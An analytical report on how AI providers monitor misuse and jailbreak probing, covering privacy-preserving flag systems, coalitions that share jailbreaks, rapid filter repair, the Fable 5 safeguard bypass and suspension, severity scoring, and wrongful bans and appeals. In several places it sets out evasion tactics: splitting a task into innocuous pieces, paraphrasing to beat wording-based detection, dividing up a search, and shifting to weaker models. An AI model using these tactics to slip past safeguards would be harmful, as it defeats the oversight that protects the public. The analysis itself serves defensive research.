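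2. Anthropic's automated systems read a rolling window of this traffic. They look for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for signs of stolen credentials.
3. If they find a pattern, they send a flag to the customer, whose own staff decide what to do.

Pogorelec (2026) adds in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that each flag arrives as a "Safety Case" without prompts or responses, and the customer's security team can retrieve those from its storage. On Amazon Bedrock and in Google-managed deployments, the cloud company runs the checks instead of Anthropic. The filters that judge single requests stay in place.

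OpenAI's equivalent is Private Safety Processing. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) lists people who "repeatedly probe safeguards" or coordinate across accounts among the risks the company wants to detect. For customers with zero data retention, the text stays on infrastructure they control. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions and send OpenAI an alert with a category and a severity. OpenAI can decide on enforcement from that alert, but its staff can't read the conversation behind it. The customer gets the full alert and can share the text with OpenAI to appeal.

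| | Anthropic's June rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing with zero data retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the text | Anthropic or the cloud company | The customer | The customer |
| Which people can read it | Anthropic's approved reviewers, mainly after a flag | The customer's staff | The customer's staff, and OpenAI's if the customer shares it |
| Who acts on a flag | Anthropic | The customer | OpenAI can enforce; the customer investigates |

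Convective, a consultancy that read the implementation guide, reports in *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You* that OpenAI began rolling its system out on 22 September. The system saves an interaction only if a safety classifier refers it or a sampling policy selects it. It encrypts the text and keeps it in the customer's storage for 30 days, while OpenAI keeps an index of where each record is.

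Storing less is better for privacy, but it reopens the problem of harmless-looking pieces. Suppose that an attacker splits a task into ten pieces, that the classifier refers none of them and that the policy samples 5% of requests. The chance that the system saves at least two pieces, the minimum for seeing any connection, is:

1 − 0.95^10 − 10 × 0.05 × 0.95^9 ≈ 9%

It would be 62% at a sampling rate of 20%. These rates are invented, and the classifier could refer many more requests than it blocks, as the first stage of Anthropic's filter does. Still, the choice of which requests to save may matter more than how good the model that later looks for a pattern is.

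OpenAI's current rules for developers also allow it to withdraw zero data retention from a specific customer for specific models, after written notice. Under one version, OpenAI keeps the text in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure and excludes it from human review unless the law requires review. A stricter version, for investigating or preventing severe risks, lets staff read whatever the classifiers flag. The companies are closer than their August announcements suggested, because both want a searchable record and OpenAI reserves the right to hold some of it.

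### When customers review their own flags

A customer's security team can often judge a flag better than the provider can. It knows that the engineer works on the login page and that the penetration tester has a contract, which Anthropic says it can't see. If someone has stolen an API key, or an AI agent has started breaking into internal databases, the customer is the victim and has good reason to act.

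This reasoning fails when the customer is the attacker. The platform in the chikungunya case had built its own fallback for requests that Claude would refuse, and its developers would have been very unlikely to report themselves. Both companies limit their schemes to eligible customers, which should exclude most operations of this kind, but they judge an organisation's eligibility at one point in time. In a small firm, the person who receives the flags may be the person who caused them. A customer that holds the evidence may also be able to delete it, although OpenAI's index should help OpenAI notice a missing record.

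OpenAI's design handles a hostile customer better, because OpenAI receives the alert and can act on it without the customer's agreement. But OpenAI would have only a category and a severity to act on. A penetration tester and a criminal might both trigger a "cyber, high" alert, and OpenAI would have to rely on the customer to explain the difference. It might also mistake a refusal to share the text for a sign of guilt, when a law firm, for example, may refuse because the text belongs to its clients.

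Patterns that span customers are even harder to detect. Suppose one operation uses stolen keys from 20 companies and sets off three flags at each. Somebody who could see all 60 flags might also find the same odd wording in them. Each company's security team would see only three, which a penetration tester could set off in a morning. OpenAI could notice a rise in one category of alert across its customers, but not that the wording was the same. Anthropic stresses in its announcement that monitoring has to correlate data "across time and accounts", which its new system can do within one customer. It doesn't explain how the system would do this for accounts at different companies. Where Amazon or Google runs the checks, the data stays inside that company's environment, which probably makes it even harder to compare flags across customers.

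A provider could recover some of this by keeping fingerprints of flagged requests centrally and looking for matches. That would catch copied wording with a modest loss of privacy, since a match would reveal that two customers had sent nearly the same request.

The greatest loss may be to the filter itself. When Anthropic keeps a conversation in which a jailbreak worked, it can study the technique and repair the filter for everyone. Under the new system, its staff can't see the conversation, and Anthropic doesn't use the text to train classifiers. Anthropic may learn nothing from a jailbreak that succeeds at a bank unless the bank chooses to share it. Anthropic still gets plenty of examples from consumers and ordinary business customers, so the loss is serious mainly for techniques that appear only in zero-retention traffic.

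### The case against keeping prompts

The simplest objection to storing prompts is that thieves can steal them. Thirty days of a company's conversations with an AI model might include its source code and merger plans, and a provider that holds such records for thousands of companies is a very attractive target. Having each customer store its own conversations splits up that target, but it also makes each customer responsible for a new collection of sensitive records, which some will guard less well than Anthropic would.

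Courts can also demand any records a provider has kept. In 2025, in a copyright suit by *The New York Times*, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including ones users had erased. OpenAI said the order didn't affect customers with zero data retention because it had never kept their data. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* notes that neither company has addressed whether a suit against the provider could extend to logs on a customer's servers.

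For lawyers, access by an outsider can be a problem even if nothing leaks, because sharing a client's confidences with a third party can put legal privilege at risk. Anthropic found that many customers have rules about who may see material such as privileged documents and drug-safety reports, and that they wanted any human reviewer to be one of their own staff. Customer-held storage meets this need fairly well.

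It doesn't fully answer people who object to the provider's software reading their text at all. Promising that employees can't see the text is weaker than promising that the provider's systems can't, and the customer has to trust that the software reports only what the provider says it does. Sai Deep Tetali, who leads OpenAI's privacy infrastructure team, proposes technical guarantees in a talk, *Improving Safety with Privacy*. They include confidential computing, which processes data in protected hardware that the machine's operator can't look into, and remote attestation, which proves to an outsider what software is running there. Tetali lists software updates among the unsolved challenges. Updates seem especially awkward here because a provider has to change its detectors whenever attackers change their methods, and each change gives the customer new code to trust.

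Storing all traffic also affects users who did nothing wrong. If one account in 10,000 belongs to a prober, the provider keeps the conversations of 9,999 other users for each prober it hopes to find. Reading the records automatically and deleting them promptly makes this less intrusive, but people may still avoid asking about an illness or a dispute at work if they know that a record exists. For employees, customer-held storage could be worse than the June rule, since their employer holds the record and reviews the flags. An employee who asks Claude how to report the company's misconduct would probably rather have the question seen by a stranger at Anthropic than by their employer.

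Individual subscribers can't use either scheme. OpenAI's zero-retention controls don't cover its consumer plans, and Anthropic stored consumers' conversations before the June rule and still does.

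## Groups of attackers who share what they find

Linking accounts works against one person who pretends to be many, but not against a coalition of real people who divide the search for a jailbreak or share what they find. The members have their own passports, bank cards and home networks, so even a perfect identity check would only confirm that they are different people.

### Why a budget for each account fails

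Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 5,000 chance of producing a universal jailbreak. Someone who makes 200 attempts has a 3.9% chance of finding one. If fifty people make 200 attempts each, they run a search of 10,000, and the chance that at least one of them succeeds is:

1 − (1 − 1/5,000)^10,000 ≈ 86%

Over a month, that is about seven attempts a day per person, too few for any reasonable volume limit to catch. The member who succeeds then tells the other 49. To keep the group's chance at 3.9%, the provider would have to cut off each member after four attempts, but the engineer in the earlier example needed four just to get help with her own bug.

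The sum treats the attempts as independent. Members who tell one another what failed will succeed more often than the sum predicts, and fifty strangers who all try the same popular tricks will succeed less often.

Detectors that look at behaviour work better against groups than limits on volume. With the invented block rates used earlier, the sequential test needed about 21 requests on average to tell a prober from a specialist. If the provider banned each member at that point, a search of 10,000 attempts would take about 480 people instead of 50. However, real members also use their accounts for ordinary things, and every request that passes the filter lowers their score. The provider should therefore run the test only on requests about the subjects the filter covers.

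A coalition also makes each ban less useful. In Redwood Research's counting argument, one confirmed catch ends the attacker's access. If fifty members split 100 harmful requests between them and a monitor catches 5% of requests, the chance of at least one catch is still 99.4%. But the provider would ban only about five members on average, and the other 45 or so could carry on. A catch is still valuable because the provider can learn from it which jailbreak all the members are using.

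It is easy to find fifty people who enjoy beating filters, but hard to imagine fifty who all want to build a weapon and can keep a secret. Someone more dangerous than the hobbyists may be reading what they post.

### How findings spread

People can share a jailbreak in several ways. Some groups split up the search for one before anyone has succeeded, and may keep the result to themselves. Sometimes one person posts a jailbreak publicly and strangers copy it without coordinating. Others sell access, usually through a tool that hides the method, so the buyers need no skill.

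*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) has the best count of openly shared jailbreaks, though it is now three years old. The study collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt websites between December 2022 and December 2023, and identified 1,405 of them as jailbreaks, from 803 accounts. Of these accounts, 632 shared a jailbreak only once. But 28 kept refining and sharing jailbreaks for more than 100 days, and the busiest posted 36 on three Discord servers over 250 days.

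The 131 "jailbreak communities" for which the study is often cited are clusters of prompts with similar wording, not groups of people. About nine in ten were small, and on average two accounts shared a small cluster for 42 days before it disappeared. The larger clusters averaged 24 accounts, seven sources and 208 days. Shen and colleagues suggest that people spread and adapted the prompts that worked and dropped the rest, which would amount to a group search that nobody organised.

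Some Discord users behaved more like a coalition, explicitly asking others not to post their prompts in public, to avoid detection. One cluster of these prompts took 109 days to reach the prompt websites and 142 days to reach Reddit.

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 is more scattered. 0DIN, which runs a bounty programme for jailbreaks, tested its catalogue of known attacks on successive Anthropic models. It found that 130 worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and at least 11 on Fable 5, which went offline during the test. Old jailbreaks work less well on newer models, but a catalogue of known attacks can't show how many new ones people are keeping private.

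Public jailbreak claims are also unreliable. Soon after Fable 5's launch, a well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator claimed to have jailbroken it. According to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*, Anthropic replied that the posted examples didn't prove a real jailbreak of its core safeguards. A provider has to test such a claim before treating everyone who copies the prompt as a successful attacker.

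### Storm-2139

The clearest documented case of selling access is a network that Microsoft calls Storm-2139. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the network's members into creators, providers and users. Creators built the tools, providers adapted and supplied them, often at several price levels, and users made images with them. Many were sexual images of celebrities who had not consented.

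The group didn't need to pass identity checks because the accounts it used belonged to victims, as did some of those in the proxy networks. Its members collected login credentials that Microsoft's customers had accidentally exposed in public, used them to enter the customers' accounts, and resold the access with instructions for producing forbidden material. teiss, citing court documents, reports that the credentials included stolen keys for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

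Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in December 2024, and the court let it seize a website central to the operation. In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but didn't name them because of possible criminal investigations. After the seizure, some suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another, and members posted the lawyers' personal details online.

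Microsoft considers this a strong deterrent. The infighting suggests that the lawsuit damaged the trust the group relied on. But Microsoft gives no figures for misuse before and after the lawsuit, so the size of the effect is unknown. A lawsuit is also much better suited to a business with a website and named sellers than to a forum where hundreds of strangers each post one prompt.

### Matching a jailbreak across accounts

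Once a provider has one copy of a shared jailbreak, it can search every account for the same wording. Sharing makes this much easier because people who copy a prompt send nearly the same text. In the 2023 data, a simple measure of how many characters differed was enough to group the variants.

Matching prompts by their wording fails when the wording changes. Shen and colleagues tested older jailbreaks on the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI released in November 2023, and about 71% of them succeeded less than 10% of the time. But paraphrasing 10% of the words in the most effective ones raised their success rate from 48% to 86%. Whatever OpenAI had changed seems to have depended heavily on exact wording. Comparing meaning is more robust, but many of the jailbreaks resembled ordinary role-playing games, so a detector that matches meaning loosely would also flag ordinary players.

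The provider can also search its stored text to see who used the jailbreak before it became public. For a jailbreak that had circulated privately for 109 days, Anthropic's 30 days of stored text would cover only the last month.

### Finders and late users

A match with a jailbreak prompt is stronger evidence that an account belongs to the group that shared it if the match predates the prompt's publication. Suppose that a private group of 50 uses a jailbreak, and that about 10 of a provider's million accounts happen to send something similar. Before publication, a search finds about 60 accounts, and about 83% of them belong to the group. If 5,000 curious people then copy the prompt from a forum, only about 1% of the matching accounts belong to the group.

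So a match alone doesn't justify treating a late user like the finder. The finder's account shows a search that took persistence and some skill, and the finder can probably search again after the filter is fixed. The late user's account may contain only one pasted message. Some late users, like the curious user described earlier, only want to see whether the trick works, while others want a forbidden answer and have no interest in the filter.

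Someone who picks up a jailbreak later may be more dangerous than the person who found it. The finder may test it with a harmless question and report it the next day, while a later user pastes it in front of a serious question about a pathogen. The provider can tell these cases apart by examining the jailbreak's wording separately from the question it carries, as Piet and colleagues did in their ten-question test. The wording indicates which technique the user has, and the question indicates what they wanted from it.

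### Repairing the filter from a few examples

If one catch exposes a jailbreak that fifty people share, a quick repair can disarm all fifty. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how much a filter can learn from very few examples. They took six published attack strategies and three language models, each protected by a filter that reads requests. The best of the five methods they tried worked like this:

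1. The provider observes one successful example of each strategy.
2. A language model writes 1,000 imitations of each example, aimed at different harmful requests.
3. The provider retrains the filter on the imitations together with harmless conversations.
4. It adjusts the threshold so that the filter refuses about as many requests as before.

New attacks using the same strategies then succeeded over 240 times less often, and attacks using variants that the filter hadn't seen succeeded over 15 times less often. The average success rate across both groups was about 1.3% after retraining with the imitations, compared with 12% after retraining without them.

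Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly, but Peng and colleagues measured this on general chatbot conversations, most of which look nothing like an attack. They also assumed that the provider could recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards. If a jailbreak evades every monitor, the provider has no example to learn from, however many people use it.

Rapid response also takes time, and Peng and colleagues write that it may be inadequate when a single answer can cause substantial harm. It works better when attackers need a long series of answers, because the provider can fix the weakness before they finish.

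A year later, Piet and colleagues found that weekly retraining also kept up with new jailbreaks, but the attacks in both studies didn't adapt to the repaired filter.

The more people use a jailbreak, the sooner someone triggers a flag and the provider quickly repairs it for everyone. This probably explains why some Discord users wanted to keep their prompts off public sites. It also means that providers see and repair popular jailbreaks most quickly, while a small, disciplined group can keep one working for longer.

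### The June 2026 suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 and had to repair a filter under unusual pressure that month. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*.

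Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes what happened next. On Thursday evening Amazon took its report to the administration, and at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. On Friday the government asked Anthropic to withdraw both models, then imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone that night. (0DIN blames Pliny's viral post for the suspension, but both Axios and Anthropic trace it to the Amazon report.)

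The dispute was about whether the bypass mattered. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the suspension by fixing the problem or pausing access. Anthropic later tested other models and found that several less capable ones, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one exploit demonstration.

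Anthropic also showed the report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert who created Microsoft's first bug bounties. Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, which Moussouris wrote, says the researchers had asked for repairs to flawed code and then, with several manual steps, produced scripts that test the repairs. Defenders do this every day, and Moussouris argued that no one could remove the ability without making the model worse at defence. Anthropic chose the reviewer, which is a reason for some caution, but Moussouris wasn't paid for the review, according to an article in *The Atlantic* quoted by Willison (2026).

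The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and service returned on 1 July with the new classifier. Tom's Hardware points out that the classifier targets the reported request and leaves the model's abilities unchanged. It also flagged more harmless coding work.

Moussouris was wrong that the behaviour couldn't be blocked, but right that blocking it would hinder defenders. Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* complains that routine coding and debugging is "the daily work of defense", and that most organisations will never qualify for the less restricted Mythos. Rapid repair avoids hindering legitimate work only when the filter can learn a visible difference between attacks and ordinary requests. The 2024 experiment found almost no such harm, probably because its attacks looked very different from ordinary conversation, while the requests in the Amazon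 report looked like ordinary programming.

### Scoring how serious a jailbreak is

The trouble in June arose partly because Anthropic, Amazon and the government had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. In July, Anthropic published a draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

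A jailbreak gets a score on each of the four axes mentioned earlier, which Anthropic calls capability gain (what the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools), breadth, ease of weaponisation and discoverability. The sum determines a provisional level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. On Anthropic's account of the facts, the Amazon bypass would probably be rated CJS-0. The government might have disputed the capability gain score, so the scale clarifies the disagreement but doesn't settle it.

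The discoverability axis accounts for sharing. A jailbreak that is public, or almost as easy to find as a public one, gets the highest score. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets zero. Posting a jailbreak on a forum can therefore raise its severity even though the model and the technique haven't changed.

This gives researchers a good reason to report privately, but the rule for confidential reports seems too generous. Other people can find the same technique even if the reporter keeps it private. Amazon's researchers found their bypass within about two days of the launch, so others could presumably have found it that week. A provider could check by searching its traffic for the technique. If a dozen unrelated accounts had already found it, a score of zero would be wrong, even if nobody had published it.

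A jailbreak can also become less severe as other tools gain the same ability. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. The capability gain would have been high in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but it is zero today because every scanner detects it.

The baseline for scoring jailbreaks changed again in September. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, can build complete cyberattacks on its own. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. A jailbreak of Fable 5 that gives attackers only the capabilities GLM-5.3 already has should now score lower than it would have in June.

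The idea of a common scale has spread beyond Anthropic's partners. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed its own system for rating jailbreaks. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, compares it to CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws.

### Bounties and sharing between providers

A bounty, a payment for reporting a flaw, gives people who find a jailbreak an alternative to publishing or selling it. Peng and colleagues expect bounties to help providers learn about jailbreaks sooner, particularly if most people who find them mean well and use the same methods as attackers. Anthropic has a HackerOne programme and is setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock.

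Reporting jailbreaks to developers is still harder than it should be. Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only developers of leading models with any concrete route for reporting them. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many of these companies before release. Even with those contacts, Gleave finds that companies dispute how severe a jailbreak is, set their own timetable for repairs and don't guarantee that they will act. Researchers who get no answer have more reason to publish their jailbreaks.

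A report to one company may also matter to the others. In the 2023 study, the most effective jailbreaks had been written for ChatGPT, but they succeeded at least 91% of the time on models from four other developers. Defences have become very uneven since then. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, compared four models in July under identical conditions. The safeguards on Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, but an attacker could reliably jailbreak either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300. A group that can't get past the strongest filter can take its questions to a weaker one, so a provider that doesn't share a repair may only send the group to another company's model.

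Anthropic has promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks and to share the safeguards it builds in response, so that others can test them. Providers could also exchange the jailbreaks themselves, but a shared collection of working jailbreaks would be very damaging if it leaked. Exchanging the names of suspected users would be worse, because one company's mistake could lock an innocent person out everywhere. Sharing fingerprints of known jailbreaks largely avoids both problems, though fingerprints can detect only close copies.

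Good-faith researchers also share findings, and their traffic can look exactly like that of a coalition of attackers. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* draws on 19 public competitions and 8.5 million conversations in which people tried to break AI models. No criminal group is known to have divided up a search on that scale. The organisers can tell a provider about a competition in advance, but not about a participant who practises on an ordinary account the week before. Amazon's researchers also worked as a team, trying requests on several models and passing on what worked. Anthropic could not have told from those requests whether the results would go into a confidential report or onto a forum.

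## Sanctions, wrongful bans and appeals

A provider often has to act on an account before it knows whether the user is an attacker, a researcher or a specialist with an unusual job. Its options range from a warning email to a call to the police. The provider should require more evidence for responses that would do more harm to an innocent person.

### Matching the response to the evidence

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists most of the options in current use. When an account reaches a risk threshold in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, automated systems may review it in more depth, and sometimes a person does too. OpenAI can then monitor the account more closely, block more of its requests, suggest that the user apply for a vetted access programme, withdraw advanced biology or cyber features, or suspend or ban the account. The table gives a suggested level of evidence for each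 main response.

| Response | Cost to an innocent user | Evidence it should need |
|---|---|---|
| Rerouting one request to a weaker model | One worse answer | A flag on that request |
| Warning | Worry, and perhaps avoiding legitimate questions | Several flags that don't all come from one question |
| Stricter refusals for one user | Less help on some subjects | A pattern more typical of probers than of specialists |
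| Temporary loss of a model | Days of lost work | The same pattern, confirmed by a person unless waiting is dangerous |
| Permanent ban | Lost work, data and money | A reviewer's finding that the user broke a stated rule |
| Referral to the police | A criminal investigation | Signs that the user plans to hurt people |

Rerouting is already routine. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), severity and repeat behaviour affect what happens after OpenAI escalates a case for enforcement. Warnings can be automated. OpenAI told EU regulators that in 2024 an automated system tracked each account's violations, warned the user and could close the account if the misuse continued, though human reviewers had typically confirmed the individual violations. A warning also gives a real attacker reason to be more careful, so a provider that is close to confirming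 serious misuse may prefer not to send one.

Referring a user to the police is a separate decision that depends on whether the user may hurt someone. To judge this, OpenAI staff reviewing accounts flagged for possible violence look at the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. Probing a filter is only weak evidence that a user may hurt someone, since the user may be a safety researcher.

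The tradeoff can be written as a simple rule. If a sanction costs an innocent user *C* and prevents harm worth *B* when the user is a prober, it is worth imposing when the chance of probing, *p*, satisfies:

p > C / (C + B)

Suppose, in arbitrary units, that a ban costs an innocent user 100 and prevents 300 of harm, while stricter refusals cost 5 and prevent 240. Compared with doing nothing, a ban is worthwhile above 25% and stricter refusals above about 2%. But a provider that could impose stricter refusals should ask what a ban would add. It would add 95 to the cost and only 60 to the harm prevented, so it needs:

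p > 95 / (95 + 60) ≈ 61%

A ban should therefore require more than twice as much evidence when a good milder sanction is available. In the earlier base-rate example, 1.9% of flagged accounts belonged to probers. That share is slightly too low to justify stricter refusals and far too low to justify a ban.

The weak point is *B*, which is so large when the feared harm is a biological weapon that almost any suspicion seems to justify almost any sanction. A provider can limit this by setting the values before it looks at a case and by counting only the harm that the sanction would prevent. This excludes harm that the filter already stops and harm that the attacker could do just as well with another company's model.

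### Stricter refusals for one user

OpenAI uses this milder sanction in its current flagship, GPT-6 Astra. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained the model so that it can refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. *Path to Astra* (2026), also from OpenAI, adds that the company's monitoring systems take in more context for these users. Flagged users keep their accounts, and someone who mainly writes marketing copy may never notice the restriction.

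But neither announcement mentions telling the user, and nobody can appeal a sanction they don't know about. Stricter refusals can also create misleading evidence against a user. In the earlier example, the filter blocked 5% of a specialist's requests and 30% of a prober's. If the stricter setting raises the specialist's rate to 30%, and the provider counts those refusals like any others, the specialist's record will look exactly like a prober's from then on. The sequential test would end after about 14 more requests on average. To avoid this, a provider should record which setting applied to each request, or score the requests as if the ordinary setting had applied. It could also let the stricter setting expire after a month without new evidence.

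OpenAI also monitors whether Astra itself is taking unauthorised actions and stops the task if it is. In ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but on the API the task ends. OpenAI expects this to interrupt some legitimate work, including long-running tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. These interruptions concern the model's behaviour, so a provider shouldn't count them as evidence against the user.

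### Suspending one user or a whole organisation

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes enforcement on the API, which companies use to build models into their own products. When suspicious cyber activity passes a threshold, OpenAI may temporarily withdraw access to the models concerned. If the company has supplied a separate safety identifier for each of its users, OpenAI can suspend only the user responsible, after human review and warnings. Otherwise, it may suspend the whole organisation. A customer that thinks the suspension is a mistake and needs access back within seven days can contact support.

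Customers with zero data retention face the same thresholds, but OpenAI also blocks their suspicious requests individually, sometimes partway through an answer.

Identifiers are useful even when nobody in an organisation is probing. Suppose a company has 2,000 users who each send 50 innocent requests a week, and the false positive rate is 0.1% per request. The company gets about 100 false flags a week, but the average user gets only one every 20 weeks. A limit of 50 flags a week would suspend the whole company almost every week, while hardly any user would get even three flags in a week. OpenAI could raise the limit for large customers, but then 20 flags from a real prober would be hard to notice among the other 100.

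The customer has to assign the identifiers consistently, and OpenAI has to trust it to do so honestly. The identifiers also give OpenAI a separate history for each of the customer's users, even if it doesn't know their names. That is a loss of privacy, but for most users it is probably better than losing access because of something another user did.

### Collateral bans

A collateral ban occurs when a legitimate user loses access because of a detector's error or an association with someone else. The detector may have misclassified the user's requests, or the provider may have linked the user to a banned person or suspended the account of the user's organisation.

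Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* states that if Anthropic pauses an organisation because of unusual activity, a member whose own account is in good standing sees this at login and can request a review. Warnings to API customers, however, depend on violations across the customer's entire API account, so a few users can cause the customer to get a warning.

These bans need different remedies. A reviewer can often correct a misreading by reading the requests, but can't tell from them whether someone is an accomplice or just a flatmate. In an organisation, the customer may be the only party able to find out who caused the flags. An appeal form that asks users to explain their actions is little use to someone who lost access because of another person's requests.

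Redwood Research's proposal to consider banning a bioterrorist's close associates would sometimes impose collateral bans on purpose. It doesn't cover the associates of people caught attempting a jailbreak, and some rough numbers show why it shouldn't.

Suppose that reviewers identify ten close associates in each case and the provider restricts them all. If half of bioterrorism cases involve two accomplices and the rest involve none, one associate in ten is an accomplice on average, and the provider restricts nine innocent people for each guilty one. If one jailbreaker in 20 has a single accomplice, only one associate in 200 is an accomplice, and the provider restricts 199 innocent people for each guilty one. The possible harm from jailbreaking is also usually far smaller than from bioterrorism.

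Temporary restrictions on nine innocent people may be justified when the alternative is helping someone make a weapon, but the restrictions needn't be full bans. The provider could withdraw advanced biology help from the associates and monitor their accounts until an investigator has reviewed each one. A sudden ban could also warn real accomplices before the police are ready to act.

Banning one member of a coalition leaves the others free to continue. Searching other accounts for the same jailbreak can find them, and it gives direct evidence about each person regardless of whom they know. Banning the member's associates is less reliable, because coalition members may know one another only from a forum, while a prober's closest associates are likely to be relatives and colleagues.

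### What users report and what providers confirm

On 23 October 2026, OpenAI banned a security researcher who posts as log4j for "cyber abuse". According to 凤凰网's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, the researcher said they had only been reverse engineering their own Samsung television (working out how its software operates) and had never used OpenAI's tools to find malicious vulnerabilities or build exploits. They also lost access to a balance of about $500.

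OpenAI has confirmed that it deactivated the researcher's account by mistake, but not why. Koebler (2026), in *'Reverse Engineer Anything'*, quotes Tarun Gogineni, an OpenAI engineer, who wrote that such blocks were "mostly accidental" and that Codex users may reverse engineer things. On 3 November, after 11 days, the researcher posted a screenshot of an email in which OpenAI apologised for having "incorrectly deactivated" the account and restored it. The email doesn't mention the television or reverse engineering.

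Another user had quoted almost the same apology months earlier, which suggests that it is standard wording. That user started the thread *Pro 20x Account Deactivated Due to Potential Guardrail False Positives* on OpenAI's developer forum and reported losing access on 25 June despite being approved for cybersecurity work under OpenAI's programme. When the account was restored, the subscription the user had paid for on 7 June was missing. OpenAI staff confirmed in the thread that they were investigating the reported bans, but gave no cause. Some affected users suspected a fault in billing or fraud detection. If they were right, these bans may have been unrelated to safety filters.

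A recruiter's case is even weaker evidence. In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, the recruiter attributes a ban to pasting in the résumés of candidates for jobs that involve attacking systems to test their security. This is plausible, since such résumés would be full of attack terms, but only the recruiter's account supports it.

OpenAI has admitted to one error that affected many accounts at once. IsDown's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026) reproduces status messages from 5 June, when OpenAI incorrectly suspended some users and then worked to restore their access. Madbaron complained in *Banned for no reason, terrible support* (2026) that people who waited got their accounts back, while those who appealed immediately were stuck with a final rejection. OpenAI's support team had told Madbaron that it couldn't reopen a final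 decision, even if the review came "before a broader fix was in place".

A staff member disputed that Madbaron was one of these people, saying that OpenAI had banned Madbaron a day before the mass suspension and that a specialist team had reviewed the case by hand. (The staff member dates the suspension to 5 July, but the status messages are from June.) OpenAI may therefore have had a valid, unrelated reason for the ban. The finality rule is still bad, because it punishes people for appealing before the company has found its mistake. If a provider records which detector led to each ban, it can reopen every affected case once it finds a fault, including cases where it has already rejected an appeal.

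Several users in these threads also say that OpenAI rejected their appeals almost immediately, in one case within ten minutes. OpenAI's EU report for 2024 said that a human agent reviews appeals against account terminations. Someone may have read the appeal that was rejected within ten minutes, but that would be a very quick review of an account containing months of technical work.

### Ban and appeal figures

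Public complaints can show that mistakes happen, but not how often. Anthropic publishes its total bans, appeals and reversals every six months. The table combines figures from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025), *System Trust and Reporting* (2025), report for the second half of 2025, and *System Trust and Reporting* (2026).

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturned | Overturned, as a share of appeals | Overturned, as a share of bans |
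|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Between the last two periods, bans and appeals each rose nearly eightfold, while reversals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic doesn't explain why. A faulty detector or more generous reviewers could have caused this.

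Neither percentage establishes Anthropic's error rate. For the first half of 2026, the rate would be 0.37% if everyone who didn't appeal had deserved their ban. If people who didn't appeal had been wrongly banned as often as those who did, it would be 10.6%, or about 1.2 million wrongful bans in six months. Even if reviewers never made a mistake, the published totals would be consistent with anything from 42,000 wrongful bans to well over a million.

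The share of bans overturned on appeal depends heavily on who appeals. Operators of bulk accounts may replace banned accounts instead of appealing. If ten million of the 11.4 million bans hit such accounts, nearly all the appeals would come from the other 1.4 million, and reviewers would have overturned 3% of bans on ordinary users, eight times the overall share. Innocent users may also decide not to appeal if they expect a template reply. Reviewers make mistakes too, and a provider can lower its reversal rate by rejecting appeals carelessly.

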